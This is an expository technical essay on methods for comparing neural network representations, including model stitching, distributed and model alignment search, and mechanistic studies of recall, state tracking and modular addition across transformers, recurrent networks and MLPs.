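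Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors could separate the stitched activations almost completely from the receiver's own, even though the joined network remained accurate. A receiver's late layers give an output for every possible vector, and many vectors that no image would produce still lead to "cat". Training the map on task loss favors any vector that leads to the right label, whether or not an image could produce it. The joined network can therefore classify nearly every image correctly even if the receiver would never produce the stitched activations by itself.

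### Networks that use different information

A joined network can also succeed when the sender was not trained on the receiver's task. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu trained one ResNet to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify greyscale handwritten digits. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the map between them on colour patches labelled with digits, for example red as 0 and green as 1. The digit network scored 99.0% on digits by itself. The joined network scored 100% on colours at every layer they tried, although its input contained no digits.

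They then removed the sender network. For each class, they drew a random vector and added noise to it to make thousands of artificial activations. When they fed these into an ImageNet ResNet-50 through a trained map, accuracy was 4.8% at the first block, 96.6% at the third and 100% after that. The same network scores 76.1% on real images.

Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering, and the geometry is simple. Suppose the sender's activations form one tight cluster per class, centred on $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, and $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are activations that the receiver assigns to those classes. The map only has to satisfy

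$$T(\mu_k) = v_k \quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,K$$

An affine map can send each cluster centre to its target whenever none of the centres lies in the flat surface through the others, which is almost always true of ten random points in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Points close to a centre then land close to the right target. This argument holds regardless of why the sender's activations form clusters. When Smith and colleagues made the clusters noisier, the stitching accuracy fell, as this account predicts.

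Another experiment confirms that a joined network can do well even when the map doesn't preserve what the representations mean. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was 8. The map learned the shift and the joined network did well, especially at later layers. Yet the network must represent 7 and 8 differently to tell them apart.

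Some stitches fail, however. Smith and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into one trained on pictures of birdsong recordings, using ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 88.4% when they joined the networks just before the final classifier, above the birdsong network's 78.0% on birdsong, but only 15.4% when they joined them before the first block. Early layers are a harder test because the sender hasn't yet sorted its inputs into classes. The penalties that Bansal and colleagues measured at early layers are therefore more informative than the late-layer ones, although the hacking problem remains.

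### Stricter ways to train the map

Direct matching fixes the most basic failure, since it always identifies a layer as most similar to itself. When it gives a high similarity score, the detectors also classify the translated activations as normal. But when scored by accuracy, it did little better than chance at matching layers between two transformers, and even CKA found only about a third of the matches. A method that struggles to match layers between two transformers of the same design is an unreliable way to compare a transformer with a different architecture.

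Direct matching can also be too strict, because it weights errors in every direction of activation space equally. It would penalise a stitch from A into C for failing to reproduce C's second neuron, even though C doesn't use that neuron. Conversely, a small error in a direction that matters can grow as it passes through the receiver's later layers.

Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, found this problem in large image models. They mainly studied DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Both are 24-layer transformers, so the experiment compares different training rather than different architectures. Training the map to match activations at the join made them nearly identical there but left much larger differences at the final layer. Training on task loss alone also worked poorly at early layers. With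 that method, a stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2 reached 25.1% accuracy on satellite images. When Mai and colleagues first trained the map to reproduce SigLIP2's final activations, then trained it on the task, accuracy rose to 51.7%. The two networks were the same in both cases, so a stitch may fail only because the map was poorly trained.

As a control, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of map into a single network and trained it the same way. The stitches between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 beat these self-stitches by 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points in the paper's classification summary. The paper concludes that the two models are stitchable and have complementary strengths. It also notes that if the map translated DINOv2's activations perfectly into SigLIP2's, the joined network should perform like SigLIP2 stitched to itself. A better result means that SigLIP2's layers are receiving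 something other than their usual activations, which complicates the case for interchangeability.

At layer 6, DINOv2's late layers reached 53.8% accuracy with SigLIP2's activations but only 41.5% with DINOv2's own, though the map was trained the same way in both cases. No activations can match DINOv2's better than its own, so accuracy here must measure how useful the sender's features are for the task. The map was also a small nonlinear network, more powerful than the affine maps of earlier studies. When DINOv2's activations were passed into SigLIP2 at layer 2, replacing this map with a linear one lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 26.1%.

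Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address the problem of networks that use different information. Their method relies on what the sender ignores. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until they have an input $x'$ that gives the sender almost the same activations as $x$:

$$S_{\le i}(x') \approx S_{\le i}(x)$$

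They then train the map on $x'$, using the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary images. If the two networks rely on the same features, the receiver should respond to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, and the map learns a useful translation. If the sender classifies by a single coloured pixel, $x'$ may preserve that pixel and little else. The receiver then responds to what looks like noise, the map learns the wrong targets, and the joined network fails on ordinary images. The targets have to come from the receiver because the correct labels don't depend on its response to $x'$, so training on them would hide the disagreement.

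They tried this with four senders and one ResNet-18 receiver trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a network trained from a second seed, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images where the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity at late layers for all four, even with direct matching. With the new method, similarity fell more steeply from each sender to the next, and it soon dropped to chance for the network trained with the added pixel. The team measured how closely the joined network's predictions agreed with the receiver's on each image, which tests interchangeability better than accuracy does because it doesn't reward a joined network for outperforming the receiver.

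Invariance-aware stitching also showed clear differences between networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) and networks without that training. It showed the most similarity between pairs of resistant networks. Ordinary stitching had suggested that resistant and non-resistant networks were functionally similar.

Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that no independent standard of functional similarity exists to check their method against. No single way of training the map was best for every architecture. With transformers, matching the receiver's outputs generally gave the highest similarity, but also made the map more likely to exploit clues that neither network had learned to use. Their experiments cover only image classifiers. They repeated the experiments on another convolutional design and on vision transformers, but each time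 compared only networks of the same design, so their results don't show how a recurrent network and a transformer differ.

### What stitching would miss in the counting task

Suppose we stitched the counting GRU from the first section into the transformer that counts from scratch. The stitch would replace the transformer's hidden states at every position, so any attention layer after the join would attend to translated GRU states. Each of those states encodes whether the GRU was in the demonstration phase or the response phase. The transformer could therefore get the right answer by counting the states from each phase, without using the GRU's running count.

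The joined network might then perform perfectly, even though swaps of the count between the two networks would mostly fail. A stitch can't reveal this failure because the sender processes the same input the receiver would have, so the count in the state never conflicts with the tokens in the sequence. Interchange interventions, including the swaps in MAS, create that conflict by taking the source from a different input.

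## How matched subspaces are swapped between two networks

Model alignment search (MAS) has to learn which parts of two networks' hidden states match before it can swap a part from one network into the other. It learns this by extending distributed alignment search (DAS), which works on a single network.

### Finding a variable in one network

DAS starts from a hypothesis, for instance that a GRU trained on the counting task keeps a running count. The researcher chooses the variable, the layer, and the number of coordinates to swap, $k$. The procedure is then:

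1. Draw a source sequence and a target sequence, and pick a position in each. Run the hypothesised algorithm up to both positions, overwrite the target's count with the source's, and let the algorithm finish the target sequence. What it outputs from there on is the counterfactual behaviour.
2. Run the network on both sequences up to the same positions and save its hidden states.
3. Rotate both states with a matrix $Q$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the target's state with the source's, and rotate the result back.
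4. Let the network continue from the altered state, and record how much probability it gives to the counterfactual behaviour.
5. Adjust $Q$ to raise that probability, without touching the network's own weights, and repeat with other pairs.
6. Once training has finished, run steps 1 to 4 on new pairs to measure the IIA.

As a formula, step 3 is

$$\hat h = Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h^{\text{trg}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{src}}\big]$$

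where $h^{\text{trg}}$ and $h^{\text{src}}$ are the saved target and source states, $\hat h$ is the state that replaces $h^{\text{trg}}$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones followed by zeros, so $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and $I-D$ keeps the rest. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(Q) = -\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p\big(c_m \mid x_m, \hat h_m\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs, $x_m$ is the target input, $c_m$ is the counterfactual behaviour, and $p$ is the probability the network gives it.

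$Q$ has to remain a rotation while gradient descent changes it. The usual software therefore computes $Q = e^{S}$ from a matrix $S$ for which $S^{\mathsf T} = -S$. Then $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = e^{-S}e^{S} = I$ for any such $S$, so training can adjust $S$ freely. Gradient descent can't adjust the number of coordinates, $k$, in the same way because the entries of $D$ are either 0 or 1, so researchers train a separate rotation for each of several values of $k$ and keep the best. In most of their counting experiments, Grant and colleagues tried two values of $k$, 16 and half the size of the hidden state.

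Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and judges whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two, so that both pairs are equal or both unequal. The hypothesis was that the network first decides whether each pair is equal, then compares the two answers. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer, while an exhaustive search over groups of neurons got no higher than 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. (The scores are for the swaps used in training, from the best of three runs.)

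A subspace with a perfect score can still contain finer structure. Geiger and colleagues also found a subspace of BERT with an IIA of 1.00 for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". A second rotation, trained inside that subspace, split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (IIA up to 0.98). BERT was storing the two words there, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same test on the equality network scored at chance, so that network had stored the relation and discarded the objects.

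In small untrained networks that performed at chance, distributed alignment search (DAS) couldn't raise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at all. It began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large enough random network contains some directions that happen to steer the output as required, so an untrained control is worthwhile when hidden states are wide.

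### From one network to two

Running DAS on two networks separately can show that both match the same algorithm, but not that their representations are interchangeable. DAS finds where a network stores a variable, and two networks can encode its values differently. Suppose one network has a coordinate equal to the count, while another has a coordinate equal to the count's natural logarithm. Both could pass DAS perfectly, because each network's later layers use that network's encoding. But if we moved a 3 from the first network to the second, the second network's later layers would treat it as a count of about 20.

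Grant trained GRUs on three versions of the counting task. The correct number of responses was the number of demonstrations in the first version, the remainder when that number is divided by 4 in the second, and that number rounded to the nearest multiple of 3 in the third. DAS aligned each type of GRU with a single numeric variable, but MAS showed that GRUs trained on different versions represented number differently.

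MAS gives each network its own map into shared coordinates. To swap a variable from network $j$ into network $i$, it computes

$$\hat h_i = Q_i^{-1}\big[(I-D_i)\,Q_i\,h_i^{\text{trg}} + D_{ij}\,Q_j\,h_j^{\text{src}}\big]$$

The symbols are:

- $h_i^{\text{trg}}$ is the hidden state of network $i$ on the target input, with $d_i$ neurons, and $h_j^{\text{src}}$ is the hidden state of network $j$ on the source input, with $d_j$ neurons.
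- $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ are the learned maps, one for each network. In Grant's experiments, each is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a learned constant, which allows for networks whose activations differ in overall size.
- $I$ is the identity matrix of size $d_i \times d_i$, and $D_i$ is a matrix of the same size with $k$ ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- $D_{ij}$ has the same $k$ ones but is $d_i \times d_j$, so it takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source and pads or trims the result to fit the target.
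- $\hat h_i$ is the altered state from which network $i$ continues.

If $i=j$, this is the DAS formula. In the experiments between architectures, $h$ is a GRU's hidden state, an LSTM's two state vectors joined end to end, or a transformer's residual stream after its first layer.

The swapped coordinates can represent one variable, such as the count, or everything that affects behaviour, which Grant calls the "Full" variable. Swapping the Full variable requires no hypothesis about the algorithm, because after a successful swap the target network should continue as the source network would have. Swapping only the count is more specific, because the target must combine the source's count with its own phase.

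### A worked swap

Consider two made-up networks with two neurons each. Network A stores the count on its first neuron and the phase on its second, with −1 for the demonstration phase and +1 for the response phase. Network B stores the count along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the phase along (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the maps are

$$Q_A=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q_B=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

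A, the source, has received three demonstration tokens and no trigger, so its count is 3, its phase is −1, and its state is (3, −1). B, the target, has received ten demonstration tokens and the trigger, and has given three responses. Its count is 7 and its phase is +1, which makes its state

$$7\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 1\,(-0.8,\ 0.6) = (3.4,\ 6.2)$$

Multiplying this by $Q_B$ gives the shared coordinates (7, 1). We replace the 7 with A's 3, keep the 1, and convert back:

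$$3\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 1\,(-0.8,\ 0.6) = (1.0,\ 3.0)$$

B should now produce three more response tokens, rather than seven, and then the end marker. It should stay in the response phase, even though A was still in the demonstration phase.

Both of B's neurons changed, although we swapped only one variable. If we had copied the value of A's first neuron directly into B's first neuron, B's state would have been (3, 6.2), which encodes a count of 6.76 and a phase of 1.32. If we had swapped both shared coordinates, B's state would have been (2.6, 1.8), which encodes a count of 3 and a phase of −1. B would then have gone back to predicting demonstration tokens.

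MAS also requires the reverse swap to work. Moving B's count of 7 into A gives A the state (7, −1). A is still in the demonstration phase, so if two more demonstration tokens and the trigger follow, it should produce nine responses.

Real hidden states are noisier, but they can have a similar layout. Grant and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a GRU trained on the counting task along their two main directions of variation. The state moved along a line during the demonstration phase, jumped sideways at the trigger, and moved back along a parallel line during the responses.

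### The loss and the reported score

Write $\mathcal L_{ij}$ for the DAS loss when network $j$ supplies the source and network $i$ is the target. For $N$ networks, MAS minimises the average over every combination:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal L_{ij}$$

With two networks, there are four terms: A into A, A into B, B into A, and B into B. Grant trains the maps on 10,000 swaps and keeps another 1,000 for validation and testing.

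Grant considers it crucial to include swaps within each network as well as between the two. The within-network swaps push each map to put only information that its own network uses into the swapped coordinates. If $Q_A$ selected activity that doesn't affect A's behaviour, A-into-A swaps would leave that behaviour unchanged when it ought to change, and the loss would rise.

MAS reports the lowest IIA across swap directions. If A-into-B swaps succeeded 98% of the time and B-into-A swaps 30% of the time (invented figures), MAS would report 0.30, whereas the average, 0.64, would suggest a moderate match.

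MAS also needs fewer maps than stitching because it uses only one per network. Stitching in both directions between every pair of $n$ networks takes $n(n-1)$ maps, while MAS takes $n$, so ten networks need 90 maps with stitching and 10 with MAS. However, Grant compared only two networks at a time, and notes that aligning more at once might make the maps worse or might help isolate what all the networks use.

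### Why MAS is stricter than stitching

A stitch can draw on the sender's behavioural null space, but MAS penalises this. Suppose network A has a third neuron that also tracks the count but has no effect on later computation. A stitch from A into B could take the count from that neuron and still perform perfectly. In MAS, the same choice would fail when B was the source, because B's count would be written into a neuron that doesn't affect A's behaviour, and A would continue from its old count.

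A stitch also differs from a MAS swap in that it replaces B's entire state, so it needs only one working state for each behaviour. Whenever A has three responses left, the stitch can give B the same vector, as long as that vector makes B respond three times. A MAS swap leaves B's other coordinates unchanged. These vary from one sequence to the next, even when B has three responses left, and the incoming values have to work with all of that variation.

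Grant tested pairs of GRUs with 128-neuron hidden states, trained on the counting task. One set of tests limited the rank of the stitching matrix (the number of independent directions it can pass on), and the other varied the number of coordinates that DAS and MAS swapped. Stitching was nearly perfect at rank 2. DAS and MAS scored similarly and could compress the behaviour into as few as 4 dimensions.

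We'd expect stitching to need two dimensions if it only has to transfer one number for the count and one for the phase. A likely reason MAS needs more is that some trace of the old count remains in the coordinates it doesn't replace, and that trace has to be overwritten too. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because the stitching result is for the one direction in which Grant trained the map, while the MAS result is for the worst direction. Both methods found these GRUs compatible in the end, so the rank test shows that MAS requires a closer match, but not that it rules out a false match that would pass under stitching.

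The protection against null-space activity is also incomplete, because it depends on the maps correctly separating used from unused activity, which training makes more likely but can't guarantee. Grant tries to limit the problem by looking for small subspaces, which leave less room for irrelevant activity.

### Swapping every position

A swap at one position has little effect on a network that recomputes the count from earlier positions, as the counting transformers do. Stepwise MAS applies the same formula at every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point, so the earlier positions that such a network uses also contain the source's information. If the target sequence is too short, Grant pads it with response tokens.

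Grant uses this variant for all comparisons of embeddings. An embedding encodes one token, so no single embedding contains the count, and changing the count requires changing many embeddings.

Stepwise swaps are a more lenient test. If every earlier position of a transformer contains the source's information, the count the transformer recomputes will agree with the swapped state, which removes most of the conflict that makes an interchange intervention informative. Success then shows that the two networks' states can be translated position by position, but not that both networks rely on a running count. The test is still stricter than stitching, because it keeps the target's other coordinates and has to work in both directions.

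Grant also applied stepwise MAS to copies of a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned on either toxic or nontoxic text. The copies all had the same architecture, and the score was the share of tokens predicted correctly after a swap. Swaps worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a nontoxic one. For nontoxic models, the type of partner made no significant difference. Screening a new model this way would therefore require a toxic model for comparison, since a nontoxic one wouldn't distinguish the two kinds.

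### Networks that can be recorded but not altered

MAS requires writing activity into both networks. Researchers can often record a brain's activity but not overwrite it, so they can't observe the behaviour a swap would produce and use it to learn the map into the brain. Grant simulated this with two GRUs by leaving swaps into one of them out of the training loss. The maps, trained only on the other GRU's behaviour, scored poorly when Grant tested swaps into the "inaccessible" one.

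The remedy is an extra loss that uses recordings. For each swap, we know which values the altered state ought to encode, so we can look through the recordings for a natural state of the same network that has those values. Grant calls this a counterfactual latent vector. In the worked example, B should end up with a count of 3 and a phase of +1. A suitable recording would be B's state after five demonstration tokens, the trigger and two responses. The loss pulls the altered state $\hat h$ towards this recorded state $h^{\text{CL}}$ in both position and direction:

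$$\mathcal X = \tfrac12\big\lVert \hat h - h^{\text{CL}}\big\rVert^2 \;-\; \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h^{\text{CL}}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h^{\text{CL}}\rVert}$$

The total is $\varepsilon\mathcal X + (1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L_{\text{acc}}$, where $\mathcal L_{\text{acc}}$ is the behavioural loss from swaps into the accessible network and $\varepsilon$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

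With this addition, swaps into the inaccessible GRU worked better than with ordinary stitching or a map trained only to match recorded states. Swaps into the accessible GRU still worked as well as under full MAS. But these results are somewhat optimistic, because Grant reports the training step that scored best on swaps into the inaccessible GRU, and a researcher with only recordings couldn't run those swaps to find it. Grant acknowledges the related problem that nobody can verify such a map on a brain without stimulating it, and suggests training on recordings and using stimulation only for the final test.

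Researchers have since used the counterfactual latent loss in networks they can alter freely. Combining coordinates from two natural states can produce a state the network never reaches by itself. For example, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41r$ from its centre. To reduce this problem, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) added the loss to a version of DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The altered states stayed closer to natural ones, and the swaps were as accurate as before.

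## Experiments on recall, state tracking and arithmetic

On one task, counting, trained GRUs keep a running total, while trained transformers recompute it at each position. Researchers have also trained small networks to recall an item seen earlier, track objects through a series of shuffles, and add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Most of these studies intervene within one network at a time, so they don't directly test whether one architecture could use another's states.

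### Associative recall

In associative recall, a network receives a list of keys and values, followed by one of the keys again, and must output that key's value. For example, after A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the answer is 3. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small networks of seven architectures on lists of 32 pairs. The pairings were random, so memorising them didn't help.

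Transformers usually solve this by induction, in two stages. At the position of the 3, the network first stores in the hidden state that the previous token was C. When C appears again, the network uses attention to find the position that stores this information and retrieves the 3.

To find out where each architecture links keys to values, the team corrupted the key in the list (the first C), after which the networks rarely answered correctly. They then reran the corrupted sequence with one hidden state at the input to the second layer restored from the intact run. If restoring the state at the value (the 3) recovers the correct answer, the first layer had stored the key there. If restoring the state at the query (the final C) recovers it, the first layer had already completed the lookup. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for networks with 256-dimensional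 hidden states.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based alternates a form of attention that takes little compute with short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it. The transformer reached 100% accuracy, Based 99.06% and Mamba 91.25%. The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, stayed below 10%.

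Like the transformer and Based, Mamba links keys to values as it reads, but it does so one token later than the transformer and then retrieves the answer in the same layer. The initial results suggested that Mamba worked out the answer only at the end. Arora and colleagues revised this account after intervening inside Mamba's layers, which also contain a short convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that performed reasonably well, the convolution moved information about the key to the position of the next key. In the example, the next key is F, and the convolution's four-token window at that position covers 2, C, 3 and F, which includes both the key C and its value 3.

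Arora and colleagues didn't exchange activations between architectures, but their results suggest that a swap between the transformer and Mamba at the value position would fail, because even Mamba's own correct state has no effect there. A swap between the transformer's state at the value and the output of Mamba's convolution at the next key might succeed, but an experiment that compared only matching positions and layers wouldn't test it.

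The mechanism also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues designed a version of recall, Associative Treecall, in which keys and values belong to a tree and needn't be adjacent. A similar task in English is reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then saying who ate the chicken. Without its short convolution, Mamba failed to learn ordinary recall but still learned Treecall, giving the right answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the state at the value now recovered most of its performance, as in the transformer.

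In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Boesch and Wee (2026) changed one component at a time while keeping the size of the recurrent state fixed. With 32 pairs, adding a short convolution raised recall from 0.52 to 0.98 in a gated version of DeltaNet, and from 0.15 to 0.59 in Mamba-2. They also compared two kinds of state update within a single design, and the choice changed recall by only 0.03 once both versions had the convolution. Without a convolution, a better learning rate raised recall to 0.87 in the gated DeltaNet, but Mamba-2 stayed below 0.18.

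The seed made an even larger difference on a harder test, where a long run of distractors separated four pairs from the query. Networks that differed only in their seed either solved this task or stayed near chance. One seed in ten succeeded without a curriculum, and seven in ten succeeded with a curriculum that varied the distance between the pairs and the query on a planned schedule. Comparisons of recall between architectures therefore need a seed baseline as well.

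### Tracking a state through shuffles

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) treats retrieval as a simple kind of state tracking, in which nothing overwrites a stored value. Tracking shuffled objects is harder because the result of each shuffle depends on the order the previous shuffles produced. In the standard version of the task, each token represents a rearrangement of three or five objects, and the network must give the current order after every token.

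A recurrent network can track the order of shuffled items by updating it after each shuffle. A transformer can't do this for long sequences, since each layer of attention allows only one further step. But *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) showed, in theory and in trained networks, that a few layers that process the sequence in parallel can replace a long series of recurrent updates.

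One such shortcut relies on the fact that shuffles are associative. Writing $a_1a_2$ for shuffle 1 followed by shuffle 2,

$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

so a network can combine the two pairs separately and then join the results. If every layer joins neighbouring stretches, the stretch available at each position doubles in length from one layer to the next. Seven layers are then enough for 100 shuffles, because $2^7 = 128$.

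Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for this algorithm and three others in transformers trained on sequences of 100 shuffles. They changed the first shuffle, then restored the original activations at a chosen layer for every position up to a chosen point. If the network combines stretches of shuffles that double in length at each layer, information about the first shuffle moves further along the sequence each time, so more positions must be restored at deeper layers to recover the original answer.

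Some of their networks fitted this "associative" algorithm. Others fitted a variant that first computes parity, which is whether the shuffles so far amount to an even or odd number of two-object swaps. Parity is easy to compute and rules out half of the possible orders. The network then finds the correct order among the rest by joining stretches of shuffles. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating, or of a fully parallel solution with a fixed number of layers. They caution that fitting these patterns is necessary but not sufficient for a network to be using the corresponding algorithm.

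Li and colleagues compared two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia. About half of the GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm and half the parity variant, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity variant if they hadn't. Model size made little difference, but the order of the training examples was enough to change which algorithm a network learned. Training a network on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity variant, which generalised less well to longer sequences.

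Two transformers of the same design can therefore differ in what their middle layers contain. A linear probe can recover parity from the middle layers of networks that use the parity variant, but in networks that use the associative algorithm it could do so only at the last layer or not at all. Swapping a parity subspace between the two kinds of network at a middle layer should therefore fail. Li and colleagues patched activations only within each network, so they did not test this prediction.

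The associative algorithm also suggests what would happen in a swap with a recurrent network. After four shuffles, an idealised transformer using this algorithm has the current order at position 4, after its second layer. A GRU could hold the same order in its state. If we overwrite both with the order from another sequence, all of the GRU's later predictions change. The transformer's prediction at position 8 also changes, because it combines the overwritten order at position 4 with shuffles 5 to 8, but its prediction at position 5 stays the same, because it combines shuffle 1, stored at position 1, with shuffles 2 to 5, stored at position 5. Unlike the idealised counting transformer, this one reuses an earlier state, but only at some positions.

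Recent studies that include recurrent networks on such tasks mostly compare accuracy. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote the shuffles as lines of code with occasional printouts of the state. Linear recurrent networks capable of state tracking did very well, while transformers still failed. However, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that the most popular form of recurrence can't track state either. Knowing that a network is recurrent is therefore not enough to predict whether it will succeed, let alone whether it could exchange states with another network.

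*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tests a transformer that passes its own results from one token to the next. When it did so only once every four tokens, it still computed the parity of 64 bits with 98.99% accuracy, but its accuracy at tracking five objects through 64 swaps fell from 100% to 19.60%. Parity allows shortcuts that tracking swaps doesn't, so two architectures may look alike on parity but differ on swaps.

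The theory is consistent with these results. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) constructs a recurrent network that combines $k$ elements in $k$ steps and a multilayer network that does so in about $\log k$ layers. They show that both designs can solve the task efficiently, but training might not produce these solutions.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by some number $n$. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. It places each number on a circle at the angle

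$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{n}$$

where the frequency $f$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to $n-1$ wind around the circle. Adding the angles then gives the sum, with the wrapping taken care of. With $f=1$ on the clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 at 150°. Together they make 420°, or 60°, which is the position of 2.

Later that year, Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some transformers use a different method. They called the method above the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network adds the two points as vectors:

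$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b) = 2\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\big)$$

The resulting vector points at half the angle of the sum, but its length depends on the difference between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, the vector points to 210° and has length 1. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other on the circle, it has length 0, so the network needs other frequencies to find the answer. Zhong and colleagues associated the Clock with learned attention and the Pizza with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally, though both methods could occur in one network.

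McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single algorithm, which transformers share with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of layers without attention). They relate it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers. A simplified score for candidate answer $k$ is

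$$h(k)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(k-a-b)}{n}\right)$$

All $m$ terms equal 1 at the correct answer and tend to cancel at other candidates. The number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only logarithmically with $n$.

McCracken and colleagues tested this by replacing neurons with fitted sine curves within each network, without exchanging anything between networks. In most settings, both the MLPs and the transformers remained fully accurate. After the first layer, the transformers needed more complicated curves than the MLPs did. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to a search procedure that different programs implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the limit of their result, because two such programs can't necessarily read each other's memory.

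In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of networks trained with $n=59$, including both types of transformer and two types of MLP. In the first layer after attention, both transformers arranged the inputs for each frequency in a disc, as the Pizza formula predicts. So did an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings. An MLP that receives the embeddings side by side formed a torus, a four-dimensional arrangement that keeps the two numbers separate. How a network combined its inputs affected this geometry more than whether it had learned attention.

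I find the evidence that the two transformers share a geometry persuasive, but the claim that they are nearly the same needs qualifying. Zhong and colleagues used a measure called gradient symmetricity, which is how similarly the output responds to changes in the two embeddings. The statistical distance between the transformers on this measure was 0.78, where 0 means identical. Zhong and colleagues label this a very strong difference in their table but call the distance small in the text.

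The disc is a linear projection of the torus, which makes it possible to work out what a swap would do. Treat each number's point on the circle as a complex number, $e_a$ or $e_b$. If the side-by-side MLP computes the angle of the sum by multiplying the two, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose, then

$$e_ae_b=\tfrac14\big[(e_a+e_b)^2-(e_a-e_b)^2\big]$$

A transformer's disc supplies only $e_a+e_b$. Suppose the transformer receives 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, and the MLP receives 9 and 3. If we swap the transformer's sum into the MLP but keep the MLP's old difference, the angle is about 11°, which is closest to 0, the MLP's original answer. If we also set the difference to zero, the angle is 60° and the answer is 2, though the signal is only a quarter as strong. The same pair of networks can therefore pass or fail depending on how many dimensions we swap.

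Other work finds similar structure across architectures. In a transformer studied in *Assign and Add* (2026), one neuron closely matched a formula that earlier researchers had derived for an MLP. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports similar structure in recurrent networks. These networks used six to eight frequencies, and their weight matrices had a rank of twice that number, as expected if each frequency needs one cosine and one sine. But adding two numbers requires combining inputs only once, so this task barely tests the difference between carrying a state forward and looking back over a sequence.

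Networks trained from different seeds can also learn different frequencies, which would prevent a swap even if they shared an algorithm and an architecture. No linear map can turn a circle of frequency 17 into one of frequency 21, because the two arrangements are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers. With $n=59$ there are 29 distinct frequencies, so two networks that each used five at random would have none in common about 36% of the time. A rotation then couldn't map either network's number embeddings onto the other's.

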